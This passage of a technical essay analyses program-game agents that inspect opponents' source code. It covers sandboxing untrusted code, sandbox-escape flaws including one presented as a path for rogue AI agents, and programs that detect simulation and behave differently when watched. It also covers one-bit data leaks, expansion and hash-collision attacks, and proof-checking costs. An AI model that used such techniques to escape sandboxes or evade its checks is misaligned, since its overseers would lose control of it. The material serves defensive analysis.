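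The agent can still choose the wrong branch, because the letter C looks the same from a defector as from a true cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, that one wrong bit hurts the agent as much as a complete takeover would. Running the simulation several times helps against opponents that are unsure whether a game is real, but an opponent in control of the sandbox can answer C every time. If the agent asks about more situations, such as what the opponent would do against a defector, or asks for a record of how it reached its decision, the opponent can forge those answers too.

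AbstractSpyTreeBot would have had trouble even with perfect isolation and honest answers. Its author remarked that a clever opponent could beat it by playing 5 every turn. The simulation would have predicted this correctly, and a simulator that adapts to such an opponent yields to it.

An opponent can also use a one-bit output to leak secrets from the sandbox. Suppose the sandbox contains a 256-bit secret key. In each game, the opponent's code reads one bit of the key and returns C for a 1 or D for a 0. BoxedFairBot copies that answer as its move, so the opponent's author can recover the key by watching a few hundred games, with some repeats to correct for the random cooperation. The agent therefore still has to keep secrets out of the sandbox, even if the sandbox outputs only one bit.

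The same caution applies to network access. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in the filter that decides which websites a Vercel sandbox may contact. Code inside the sandbox could misuse the exchange of digital certificates to send data to places the filter should have blocked. Vercel has to filter connections because its customers need some network access, but an agent can leave out the connection altogether when it simulates an opponent, since the opponent doesn't need one.

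### A fresh environment for each opponent

An opponent could also help a later one. If an agent reuses a sandbox, the first opponent can alter the interpreter inside it so that every later program appears to cooperate. The first opponent gains nothing from this, but a later accomplice does, and the accomplice's code contains nothing suspicious.

Destroying the sandbox after each use prevents this if the destruction is complete. In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its container service could expose data left on disk by programs that had run there before. In an agent's sandbox, such data could reveal earlier opponents' code or how the agent had set up its tests. Copy Fail changed the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory but not the disk, so restoring the disk would not have removed the change. A new virtual machine also starts with new memory.

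Program games pose a particular problem for sandboxing because a simulated program may create sandboxes too. When BoxedFairBot meets a copy of itself, the simulated copy creates its own sandbox inside the first, and the copy inside that one does the same. If every sandbox is a virtual machine, the agent needs nested virtualization, the feature involved in the DigitalOcean flaw. The agent could instead let simulated programs ask the host to start new sandboxes next to their own, but then hostile code could also send requests to the host.

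### A small verified interpreter

An interpreter is an ordinary program, so it can run inside another copy of itself without help from the hardware. It can also implement a language that has no way to mention files, the network or the functions that called it. An opponent would then have to find a bug in the interpreter to reach the host.

A small interpreter can still be unsafe. The software company Pydantic built Monty, a minimal version of Python written in Rust, to run code from AI models directly inside a host program. Pydantic's *Hack Monty 2* acknowledges that hackers broke the first version within 48 hours in April 2026. Pydantic fixed the flaws, reviewed the code again and offered $10,000 for the next escape. Rust prevents most memory errors, but Monty has no second barrier, so any code that escapes it reaches the host directly.

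The alternative is to prove that no such way out exists. In 2023 Conrad Watt and colleagues published a WebAssembly interpreter and an Isabelle proof that it follows a formal version of the language's definition. That definition lets a program access only its own memory and the functions on its list, so a correct interpreter does too. Wasmtime's developers test their much faster compiler against this interpreter by running the same programs on both and looking for differences.

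The proof does not cover the compiler that turns the interpreter into machine code, or the functions that an agent's author puts on the list. If an agent offered its opponent a function for reading files, the verified interpreter would not protect the agent's files. The list could be empty for most opponents, but a FairBot needs either a function for running other programs or an interpreter included in its own code. Including an interpreter is safer for the host but slower, because each interpreter in the chain multiplies the time taken by the one inside it.

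## Opponents built to use up time and memory

An opponent running in a sound sandbox cannot access the agent's files or change its move, but it can delay the agent. A two-line program can run forever, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. A simulator therefore has to start running an opponent's code without knowing how long it will take. Parsers and proof checkers are usually fast, but some small inputs take them minutes or hours to process.

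### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | How it works | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not halting | The opponent's code loops forever. | Simulators |
| Halting too late | The opponent finishes within the game's time limit but leaves the agent too little time to finish too. | Simulators |
| Expansion | A small file describes something enormous, and the agent builds it in memory. | Parsers, proof checkers |
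| Worst case | A valid input makes a normally fast algorithm very slow. | Parsers, code verifiers, proof checkers |

An opponent that always loops also fails to return a move in the real game, so to profit it must detect when it is being simulated and loop only then. An opponent that halts, but too late for the agent simulating it, can behave the same way in the simulation and the game. In the game it has the whole time limit to itself, whereas the agent must fit both the simulation and its own work into the same limit.

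Running out of memory can be worse than running out of time. A timer can interrupt a slow inspection and let the agent return some move, but if the process uses too much memory, the operating system may kill it before it returns anything.

### The cost ratio

One way to compare such attacks is to divide the defender's cost by the attacker's, with both in the same unit, such as bytes or seconds of computing. At a ratio of 1, an attacker has to spend as much as the agent does. Nested definitions can push the ratio into the millions:

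```
a = "C"
b = a a a a a a a a a a
c = b b b b b b b b b b
...
j = i i i i i i i i i i
```

Each line after the first repeats the previous definition ten times, so `b` stands for ten letters, `c` for a hundred and `j` for a billion. The file is 224 bytes, but an agent that writes out `j` in full needs a gigabyte, about 4.5 million times as much. If the attacker adds one more line of 24 bytes, the agent needs ten gigabytes.

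Attackers have used this trick against programs that read XML, where it is called "billion laughs" because the usual version repeats the word "lol". The damage depends on whether the program expands the definitions. A parser that stores `j` as ten references to `i` needs hardly any memory until a later step, such as a text comparison, writes out the full text.

The attacker also has to find a harmful input. But the same file works against every agent with the same recognizer, so the attacker can reuse it in many games without repeating the search.

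### Quinn's nine-second pause

In the 2013 tournament, Quinn used a program that halted too late:

```
QuinnsEntry(opponent):
    if opponent is a CooperateBot:
        return C
    wait 9 seconds
    return D
```

The program finished a second before the 10-second limit. A rival that simulated it once had less than a second left for everything else, and a rival that simulated it twice timed out. Quinn explained in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that any rival thorough enough to run the program twice would find out that it defects and defect in return. If such a rival timed out instead, it would lose a point and Quinn would lose nothing.

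This delay gains the attacker nothing in a single game between two players who care only about their own points. It helps only in a tournament, where the attacker's rank also depends on the rivals' totals, as a participant pointed out before the contest. Mennen agreed but expected the effect to be small with many entries, and someone replied that it would add up if every competent author did it. After the contest, another participant suggested changing the payoffs, for example to −1 for both players, so that nobody would want an opponent to run forever.

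Quinn's entry scored 33 points in the official run and tied for seventh. In the 100 repeats that a commenter ran, it had the highest average, at 37.08. The pause probably contributed little to that average. It could lower rivals' scores, but Quinn gained nothing when a rival timed out instead of defecting, and would have lost 2 points against a rival that would otherwise have cooperated.

Selbram's entry, which in effect always defected and did not rely on a delay, came second with 36.15 points. It earned 3 points against each of the three CooperateBots, while Quinn's earned only 2 against each because it cooperated with them. Quinn's entry still finished 0.93 points ahead, so it must have earned about four more points than selbram's against the other entries.

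Those points probably came from the first branch of Quinn's program, which cooperated with CooperateBots to trick rivals that test how an opponent treats them. Such a rival simulated Quinn's program against a CooperateBot, saw it return C at once, and cooperated. Quinn then defected against the rival and got 3 points instead of 1. Two such rivals would be enough to explain the difference.

The pause did make HonoreDB's entry time out. Quinn later wondered whether this had been a mistake, because the same entry had cooperated with selbram's defector. That defector had misled HonoreDB's entry by checking whether it was an exact copy. Quinn's program had no such check, so HonoreDB's entry would probably have defected against a faster version of it. The pause therefore lowered HonoreDB's score by a point without lowering Quinn's. It was less useful against the four most complex entries, which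 all used threads to stop simulations that ran too long.

Another participant considered making their program loop forever whenever the opponent's source was short. A short opponent was probably a stand-in that a longer program was using for a test, so the loop would mostly have affected programs that simulate their opponents.

### Infinite loops in the 2020 tournament

An attacker had more to gain from using up an opponent's time in 2020, because lsusr disqualified any bot that exceeded the time limit. One participant asked whether a bot with an infinite loop would also get every bot that simulated it disqualified. Lsusr planned to test each new bot against simple bots that didn't simulate their opponents, and to remove any new bot that failed to finish. The rest would join the pool, where lsusr would remove all bots that failed to finish at the same time.

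The preliminary test catches a bot that always loops. A bot that loops only inside a simulation passes it, and the rules allowed bots to inspect the game engine to check whether they were being simulated. In the pool, the real copy of such a bot would play normally, while a bot simulating it would get stuck on the simulated copy and exceed the time limit. One line of code could therefore remove a strong rival, whereas Quinn's pause could take only one point from each rival.

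Lsusr did not regard this as cheating and told authors they simulated untrusted code at their own risk. Lsusr allowed a simulated bot to set off a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine runs out of resources, but asked for advance notice of anything like that. Lsusr preferred milder attacks, such as an infinite loop or a call to `exit()`, which shuts down the Python process running the code.

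### Hash tables

An attacker can slow down parsing as well as simulation. Almost every parser uses hash tables, for example to store the variable names it finds in a program. A hash table uses a formula to assign each item to a numbered bucket. Normally a bucket holds only a few items, so looking one up is quick. If all items land in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. For 90,000 items, that is about four billion comparisons.

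Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how to choose such items on purpose. In half an hour of computing, they found 46 eight-letter strings that leave the programming language Perl's formula in its starting state. Joining any three of them gives another string with the same property, which makes 46³, or 97,336, strings for the same bucket. Perl took 6,506 seconds to store about 90,000 of these, but less than 2 seconds to store a similar set designed for a different version of Perl.

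The reported ratio of the victim's time to the attacker's is almost 2, since an hour of preparation kept the victim busy for nearly two hours. That ratio applies only to the first attack, because an attacker can reuse the strings without preparing them again. Doubling the number of strings also quadruples the victim's work.

Their other main target was Bro, a program that inspects network traffic for signs of an attack. Bro normally handled about 1,200 connection requests per second on their machine, but only 24 per second when they chose the addresses and port numbers to collide. An attacker with less bandwidth than a dial-up modem could make Bro miss 71% of the traffic, and could then send a different attack in the traffic Bro missed.

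Crosby and Wallach recommend a formula that depends on a random key, which the program picks when it starts, so the attacker can't calculate which items will collide. This defence suits program games because the opponent can read the formula in the agent's source but not a key that the agent draws later. A fixed key written into the source gives no protection.

### A harmless program that takes hours to verify

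Before Java runs an untrusted program, its bytecode verifier checks that the program uses each value according to its type, so that it can't, for instance, treat a number as a memory address. In *A denial of service attack on the Java bytecode verifier*, Gal, Probst and Franz (2003) wrote valid programs that took the verifier extremely long to approve.

The verifier went through each method from top to bottom, noting what type of value each variable could hold. It repeated this until a pass changed nothing, which took only a few passes for ordinary programs. Gal and colleagues arranged the blocks of a method so that each depended on the one after it. Information then moved up by one block per pass, so a method with 1,000 blocks needed at least 1,000 passes, and doubling its length quadrupled the time.

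Java limited a method to 65,536 bytes, and verifying one of that size took up to about 40 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Twenty such methods took about 15 minutes. The code was so repetitive that it compressed extremely well, so the attack combined expansion with worst-case verification time. A compressed archive of less than 3 kilobytes kept test machines busy for minutes or hours, depending on the machine and the version of Java. Many browsers gave the user no way to stop the verification.

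Gal and colleagues objected to having the verifier give up after a set number of passes, because any cut-off is arbitrary and would reject some legitimate programs. They also thought that nobody could list all the suspicious patterns, because an attacker can always build a less obvious one. Others had proposed that the sender include the final result of the analysis. The verifier then only has to confirm that the result fits the code, which takes time proportional to the code's length. As with a proof certificate, the sender does the part that takes the most computation. A version of Java for small devices already used this method. Gal and colleagues pointed out that it makes programs larger and could shut out older ones, and they were working on a compromise. The main version of Java adopted the method anyway, starting with Java 6.

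The same researchers later predicted, in *Average Case vs. Worst Case*, that attackers would soon exploit the worst-case behaviour of all kinds of systems.

### Underpriced instructions on Ethereum

Ethereum's designers had expected attacks of this kind. Every computer that checks the network's transactions has to run the contracts in them, so the platform charges for each instruction in units called gas, and an infinite loop stops when its gas runs out. Using up these computers' time and memory is expensive only if the price of each instruction matches the work it causes.

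In September 2016 an attacker exploited an Ethereum instruction whose fee was too low for the work it required. The instruction, EXTCODESIZE, looks up the size of another contract's code, which can require reading from disk, but it cost only 20 gas. Wilcke (2016) reported in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* that attack transactions were using it roughly 50,000 times per block (the batch of transactions that the network processes together).

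In *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits replayed the attack transactions, and each took around 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. The attack had cut the network's block production rate by more than half. According to Ethereum Classic (2016), whoever was behind it spent thousands of dollars to sustain it for several weeks.

*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the price of the instruction from 20 to 700 gas. It raised the price of deleting a contract from 0 to 5,000 gas, because attackers had also used free deletions to fill the computers' memory with new accounts.

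Perez and Livshits then searched systematically for mispriced instructions. They found that division cost the same as multiplication but took about five times as long. They also wrote a program that generated random contracts and repeatedly combined the slowest ones into new contracts. After 243 rounds, one block's worth of these contracts took 93 seconds to run on ordinary hardware, although a new block arrived about every 13 seconds. On the most widely used Ethereum software, an attacker would have paid about 6 cents in fees per second of delay.

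The repair took a year and a half. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes an early proposal to charge a penalty for looking up an account that does not exist. The software has to do the lookup to determine whether the penalty applies, and by then the contract may have too little gas left to cover it. An attacker could wrap each lookup in a smaller call that ran out of gas, then start the next one from the outer call, so the developers dropped the idea.

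They eventually raised the price only for a transaction's first access to each item, and stored the data in a second form that is faster to read. In their tests, these two changes cut the time to process a block of attack transactions from 14.3 seconds to about 0.3. Researchers were still working on the pricing a decade after the first attacks, and *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) presents evidence for metering different resources separately.

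A simulator that counts its opponent's steps has the same problem as Ethereum if some steps take much longer than others. In Python, a single multiplication can involve two numbers with millions of digits, so a count of a thousand steps is a very poor guide to how long the simulation will take.

### Short proofs that take long to check

An agent that accepts proof certificates doesn't have to run its opponent, but checking a proof may also take a lot of computation. In Lean and similar systems, a proof can be a single step that has the checker evaluate both sides of an equation and compare the results. This saves authors from writing out long calculations, but it also lets an attacker choose a calculation that uses up the agent's time or memory.

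The Ackermann function is an extreme example. It takes two numbers and can be defined in a few lines. Every calculation with it eventually finishes, so Lean accepts the definition. For the inputs 4 and 1 the result is 65,533, and for 4 and 2 it is a number with 19,729 digits. In principle, a one-step proof that evaluates the function can show that this second number is odd. But a checker that followed the definition literally would have to count up to that number one by one, and would never finish in practice.

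Lean Kernel Arena, the public test site for Lean checkers, lists less extreme cases. Its results from late November 2026 include a valid 111-kilobyte proof that takes the official kernel 14 seconds to check. The kernel checks Lean's main mathematics library several hundred times faster per byte. Another checker, nano-lean, checks the same proof in about a thousandth of a second, so the delay comes from the kernel's method rather than the theorem.

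File size is a poor guide to checking time. Two versions of another test, both just under 600 kilobytes, take the official kernel 1.7 and 18.6 seconds. It runs out of time on two files of only 24 and 32 kilobytes. A checker may either accept or reject these two corner cases, but an agent would still be stuck on them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* lists a checker that accepts both in about 1.1 seconds, but that checker runs out of time on a 13-kilobyte proof that the official kernel accepts in 33 milliseconds.

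An attacker can read the agent's source to see which checker it uses, then pick a proof that is slow for that checker. If the agent requires several checkers to accept, the attacker only has to stall one of them to prevent an answer. The attacker's gain depends on the agent's move when the inspection fails, because stalling a checker doesn't get a false proof accepted.

Lean's underlying theory even allows calculations that never end. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) gives a few-line example for Lean 3, an earlier version. The example uses a standard Lean axiom, which makes any two equivalent statements equal, to build an expression that turns back into itself when simplified, so a command to simplify it fully runs forever. This does not make the theory inconsistent, and it need not make a proof checker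 hang, because a checker can usually compare proofs without simplifying them.

But Abel and Coquand also cite Mario Carneiro's result that no program can decide in every case whether an expression is valid in Lean's theory. A Lean checker must therefore reject some valid proofs or run forever on some inputs. Checking a proof certificate is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer only in systems where each step is simple enough to verify directly.

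An agent could accept only certificates of that simpler kind, in which the opponent writes out every step of a calculation. The checking time then depends mostly on the size of the file, which the agent can see before it starts. The opponent has to do the calculation first, as the sender does in the repaired Java verifier. But the proofs are much longer, and an honest opponent whose cooperation follows from a large calculation might have to send gigabytes for a proof that would take one line in Lean.

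## Setting a budget and choosing a move when it runs out

When an agent's budget for inspecting an opponent runs out, the agent has to choose C or D without an answer. Its author must write that default move into the source code, where opponents can read it.

### Defecting or cooperating by default

The payoffs depend on what sort of opponent used up the budget. The agent's points come first:

| Default move | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates only if the agent does |
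|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a share *q* of timeouts comes from conditional cooperators and the rest from defectors. Cooperating then earns the agent 2*q* on average and defecting earns it 1, so cooperating is better if *q* is above one half. Most slow programs may well be honest, which seems to favour cooperating.

But *q* depends on the default move. If the agent cooperates by default, a program that stalls the inspection and then defects gets 3 points, one more than it would get by cooperating honestly. Authors would soon write such programs, and *q* would fall. If the agent defects by default, the same program gets 1 point, one less than for honest cooperation.

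Defecting by default also loses points when an honest opponent is merely slow, because both sides get 1 point instead of 2. An attacker who cares more about hurting the agent than earning points can cause this outcome on purpose, as Quinn's pause did against some rivals in 2013.

One possible compromise is to choose the default move at random. If the agent cooperates in 40% of timeouts, a defector that stalls it averages 1.8 points, still less than the 2 points for honest cooperation. The agent and a slow opponent that copies its move each average 1.4 points instead of 1, but the agent averages only 0.6 points against defectors that stall it. The chance of cooperating has to stay below one half, for the same reason that ε does.

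### Why cooperating by default can produce less cooperation

The reverse of FairBot, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They proved that two CUPODs defect against each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any statement that would come true if the programs proved it. Two FairBots make "we both cooperate" true by proving it, and two CUPODs do the same with "we both defect". In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that the logic would be the same if the moves were called A and B. Each program ends up making the move it tries to prove, so a programmer should have it try to prove cooperation.

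Critch and colleagues suspected that FairBot would exploit CUPOD, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Swapping C and D throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in FairBot's code gives CUPOD. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD gets 0 points and FairBot gets 3 for any limit on proof length that they share.

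### How a limit affects two honest simulators

Limits also cause mistakes between agents that would otherwise cooperate. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each run ends the chain of simulations with probability ε, so the chance that the chain exceeds *n* runs, counting the agent's own, is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 20 runs, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| ε | Average number of runs | Chance of needing more than 20 | Limit that keeps failures under 1% | Agent's average score against a defector |
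|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.08% | 13 runs | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12% | 44 runs | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 36% | 90 runs | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 82% | 459 runs | 0.99 |

An agent with ε = 0.1 that defects when it reaches a limit of 20 runs would defect against an exact copy of itself in 12% of games. Both sides would average 1.88 points instead of 2. With a limit of 44 runs, they would average 1.99. A larger ε also makes timeouts rarer but gives more points to defectors.

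The author might try to avoid timeouts by giving each simulated program a smaller budget than the program simulating it. An opponent that can read its budget could then detect whether it is being simulated.

Oesterheld agrees with Filan that most of this computation is wasted, since the programs only call each other until one of them happens to stop. He suggests the agent could analyse the opponent's code before running it. If it recognized another ε-grounded FairBot, it could draw the length of the chain at random from the right distribution, or note that every such chain ends in cooperation. This needs only a check for one known kind of program, not a general search for proofs. The check is also a new recognizer, and an opponent could try to fool it by passing for an ε-grounded FairBot.

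### FairBot with a limit on proof length

FairBot's budget is *k*, the length in characters of the longest proof it considers. Löb's original theorem doesn't limit proof length, so it can't show that two FairBots will find the proof they need within *k* characters. Critch proved a bounded version, published in a journal in 2019, that can show this.

Let P(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the formal system can prove, for all *k*, that if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then P(*k*) is true. By the bounded theorem, the system can then prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. FairBot meets this condition because if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate.

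The proof also has to fit within *k* characters. The system first proves the general statement "P(*k*) holds for every *k* above the threshold", and the length of that proof, *N*, does not depend on *k*. To prove the statement for a particular *k*, it adds a few lines that contain *k* written out in digits. The full proof takes about 2*N* characters, plus a constant and the number of digits in *k*, so raising the limit adds far more room than the extra digits take up. If *N* were a million, a pair with a limit of ten million would need a little over two million characters, of which only 24 would be the binary digits of *k*.

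Below the threshold, there may be no proof short enough. Both searches then fail, so both programs defect and each gets 1 point. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, FairBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, so in practice it acts as a DefectBot.

The two programs can have different limits. Critch showed that they cooperate whenever both limits are above a common threshold, provided that each program searches further when its opponent's source code is longer. The extra searching is necessary because a proof about the opponent has to include the opponent's limit, which may be a very long number.

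### How large the limit must be

Nobody has calculated the threshold for a standard proof system. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it exists, but their method does not give its size. Levine (2026) lists calculating it as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and writes that a bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, Levine suggests recording the smallest *k* at which two specific agents cooperate when using a weak proof system.

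According to Levine, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the theorem while checking this open problem, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026. Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

Their version shows how far the theory is from giving a usable number. Critch had assumed that a formal system can confirm one of its own proofs in a text whose length is proportional to the proof's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the confirmation may grow as the 16th power of the proof's length. This is enough for the theorem, because the argument only has to confirm proofs that are very short compared with *k*. But even if such a proof had only as many characters as *k* has binary digits, *k* would have to pass about 3 × 10³² to exceed the proof's length to the 16th power. The real threshold may be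 much lower, since the 16th power is only an upper bound on one step of the argument.

The search can be short even when *k* is large. Critch and colleagues note that their theorem holds whatever order the programs try the texts in. If both programs begin with the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. A programmer can therefore set a generous limit on proof length, put the most likely proofs first, and limit the running time separately.

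### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

A default move also affects how easily others can recognize the agent. Duclaux and colleagues explain why with a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

```
AntiBot(opponent):
    for text in all_texts_up_to(k):
        if checker_accepts(text, "AntiBot defects"):
            return C
    return D
```

If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. So "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer. A proof that the search failed can be longer than any text the search checks.

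It is hard to verify an opponent that cooperates only because its own search found nothing. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. This program cooperates with FairBot at every budget, but nobody knows whether FairBot, given the same budget, can prove this and cooperate in return. The answer depends on how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, which is an unsolved problem in logic.

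PrudentBot has the same difficulty. It cooperates only with opponents that would defect against DefectBot, and a FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. In the original version without limits, PrudentBot checks for that defection in a stronger formal system. It is an open question whether two PrudentBots cooperate when proof length is limited. An agent can avoid the problem if its limit is much larger than its opponent's, but two agents can't both have the larger limit.

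An author who wants other agents to recognize a program as a cooperator should therefore make it cooperate when a search succeeds. FairBot does this and defects by default.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

An agent can measure its running time with a clock or by counting steps. Clock time varies between machines, and on the same machine when other programs are running. An opponent that shares the agent's hardware can slow the agent down on purpose.

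Two honest agents may also disagree about whether time ran out. Suppose each needs nine seconds to inspect the other on a fast machine and eleven on a slow one, and both have a limit of ten seconds. The agent on the fast machine finishes and cooperates. The agent on the slow machine runs out of time and defects, so it gets 3 points and the other gets 0.

A step count depends only on the code and its input, so anyone can repeat the inspection and get the same result. An agent can also prove statements such as "the opponent returns C within a million steps", but it cannot prove from the source code alone that the opponent will finish within ten seconds. The evaluator that Duclaux and colleagues use in Lean counts steps in a similar way, with an allowance called fuel. More fuel may produce an answer where there was none before, but it never changes an answer the evaluator has already given.

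Lean's kernel recently changed in a similar way. It stops with an error when a check makes too many nested calls. Until August 2026, the limit depended on the size of the stack, the memory that the operating system sets aside for such calls, so a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The release notes for version 4.33 (Lean, 2026) describe a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the platform or how the program was compiled. Users can raise it, and some deeply nested code now requires this. Two agents that want the same verdict on a proof certificate must therefore use the same limit and the same version of Lean.

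The new limit covers only the depth of the calls, so a shallow calculation can still run for hours. Counting every step is also imperfect because some steps take far longer than others, which attackers exploited on Ethereum. An agent still needs a clock and a memory limit as a backstop. Its author should set them high enough that honest opponents nearly always reach the step limit first.

### Making the opponent pay

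Another approach is to shift the work of inspection to the opponent. Proof certificates do this by making the opponent find the proof, although the agent still needs some time to check it.

The agent could also require its opponent to spend computing time. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this against junk email. The sender would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, and the recipient could check the solution quickly. In a program game, the puzzle would have to depend on the opponent's code and on a fresh random number, so that nobody could reuse a solution or prepare one in advance.

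Honest opponents have to solve the puzzle too. If solving it takes *w* points off their score, an honest cooperator scores 2 − *w* and a successful cheater scores 3 − *w*. Cheating still scores one point more, so the puzzle doesn't deter an opponent that can fool the recognizer. It helps against people who submit thousands of programs that each waste a little of the agent's time. The deduction must stay below 1 point, or honest opponents would do at least as well by skipping the puzzle and accepting mutual defection.

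A fee for each step of the inspection is more precise, because an opponent then pays in proportion to the work its code causes. This gives authors a reason to write code that is quick to check. The agent should collect a deposit before it starts, since an opponent might not pay afterwards. The agent shouldn't keep the money, because it would then earn more by inspecting slowly.

### Payoffs that shrink with computing time

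*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) multiplies a player's payoff by a number δ, slightly below 1, for every step its program takes. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, running for a billion steps reduces the payoff by 0.1%, and running for a trillion reduces it by 63%. If the program never halts, the payoff is zero.

Such a discount lets an author calculate a budget. Suppose an inspection takes *t* steps and has probability *q* of showing that the opponent is a conditional cooperator. If it does, both sides get 2 points; otherwise the agent defects and gets 1. Inspecting is worth (1 + *q*)δᵗ on average, and defecting at once is worth 1. An agent that gives the opponent a 10% chance of being a cooperator should therefore inspect for at most about 95 billion steps. Even an agent certain that the opponent is a cooperator should stop at about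 690 billion.

Fortnow used these payoffs to extend Tennenholtz's results to programs with loops. The players' programs first compare source texts. If the texts don't match, a program simulates its opponent without a limit and then makes the move that hurts the opponent most. If the opponent never halts, neither does the simulation, and both players get zero. An author who wants points has no reason to submit such an opponent, so the equilibrium holds. A hostile author who doesn't mind getting zero can still submit one and hold the agent to zero.

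A step limit would protect the agent here. In Fortnow's game, if a player halts and its opponent doesn't, the player gets the best payoff its move could have earned, discounted for its own running time. Under these rules, an agent that gave up and defected in the prisoner's dilemma would get nearly 3 points, compared with only 1 under the 2013 tournament's rules.

### The verifier's dilemma

If inspection takes effort, an agent may do better by skipping it. Fortnow gives an example of a game where one player gets 1 point whether or not its program does the computation that the equilibrium requires. Computing takes time, so the player skips it and moves at once. The other player can then exploit this, and the equilibrium breaks down.

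In 2015 Loi Luu and colleagues described the same problem in cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum and called it the verifier's dilemma. The computers that add new blocks are supposed to check the programs in other people's transactions, but their owners earn nothing for this. When the programs take a long time to run, a computer that skips the check can start on the next block sooner. If enough computers skip it, the network accepts wrong results.

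Agents in a program game can choose whether to inspect an opponent's code. Suppose an inspection reliably identifies defectors but takes 0.02 points off the agent's score. Inspecting then lowers the score from 2 to 1.98 against an honest opponent and raises it from 0 to 0.98 against a defector, so it improves the agent's average only if more than 2% of opponents are defectors. When defectors are rarer than that, authors do better by submitting a program that always cooperates, and FairBots will still cooperate with it. Once more than half of all agents have stopped inspecting, a defector averages more than 2 points and outscores an honest cooperator.

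An agent that skips the inspection and cooperates with everyone would do badly against PrudentBot, which defects against such programs. But if proof length is limited, the proofs PrudentBot needs may be too long.

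## Several recognizers in one agent: how the risks add up

An author whose agent inspects opponents has to choose how many recognizers to include. Each one can let the agent cooperate with more programs, but it also gives hostile authors another routine to attack.

### Requiring one approval or all of them

If one recognizer's approval is enough for the agent to cooperate, an attacker has to fool only one. The agent is then no safer than its weakest recognizer, and usually less safe, because different recognizers have different flaws. Suppose an agent has five recognizers, each with an independent 5% chance of a flaw that opponents can exploit. The chance that at least one recognizer has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

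The agent could cooperate only if all five approve, but then each of them can turn away a true cooperator. The table assumes that each recognizer also rejects 20% of cooperators, again independently:

| Rule | Chance that enough recognizers are flawed for an attack | Cooperators rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | 23% | 0.03% |
| At least two approve | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| At least three approve | 0.1% | 5.8% |
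| All five approve | 0.00003% | 67% |

Real recognizers are not independent, so requiring two approvals is a worse compromise than it looks. For example, an agent that requires approval from a text comparison as well as from its other recognizers accepts only exact copies.

PrudentBot already combines two requirements, and the ε-grounded FairBot fails the one about DefectBot because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance. Oesterheld therefore used a version of PrudentBot that only requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a stated probability. If that probability is 95% and ε is 0.1, PrudentBot still rejects the ε-grounded FairBot and averages 1.2 points against it instead of 2.

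An opponent can take over the host by exploiting a flaw in just one of the routines that read its code, whatever answers the others give, so requiring every recognizer to approve doesn't prevent a takeover. Companies that scan email with several antivirus engines have the same problem. In IT World Canada's *Engineer questions security of antivirus software*, Thierry Zoller of the security company n.runs argues that adding engines can make a company less safe. He and Sergio Alvarez had found more than 80 bugs in the code that antivirus programs use to read file formats, many of which could have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. N.runs was developing a product to prevent such attacks, so it had an interest in the argument. Russ Cooper of Verizon Business replied that criminals had not been exploiting flaws of this type.

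### When another recognizer pays

A new recognizer changes the agent's score only against opponents that the existing recognizers reject and the new one accepts. Let *p* be the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator that only the new recognizer accepts, and *q* the chance of meeting a defector that only the new recognizer accepts.

| Opponent | Agent's score without the recognizer | Agent's score with it |
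|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator (chance *p*) | 1 | 2 |
| Defector (chance *q*) | 1 | 0 |

Adding the recognizer changes the average score by *p* − *q*, so it helps if *p* is greater than *q*. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *p* or *q* for real agents, and the threshold depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Recognizing a cooperator then gains 2 points and accepting a defector loses 1, so the recognizer helps if *p* is more than half of *q*.

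A takeover of the host could be far worse than losing a point. If it is as bad as losing 1,000 points and the new recognizer allows one takeover in every 10,000 games, *p* has to exceed *q* by 0.1.

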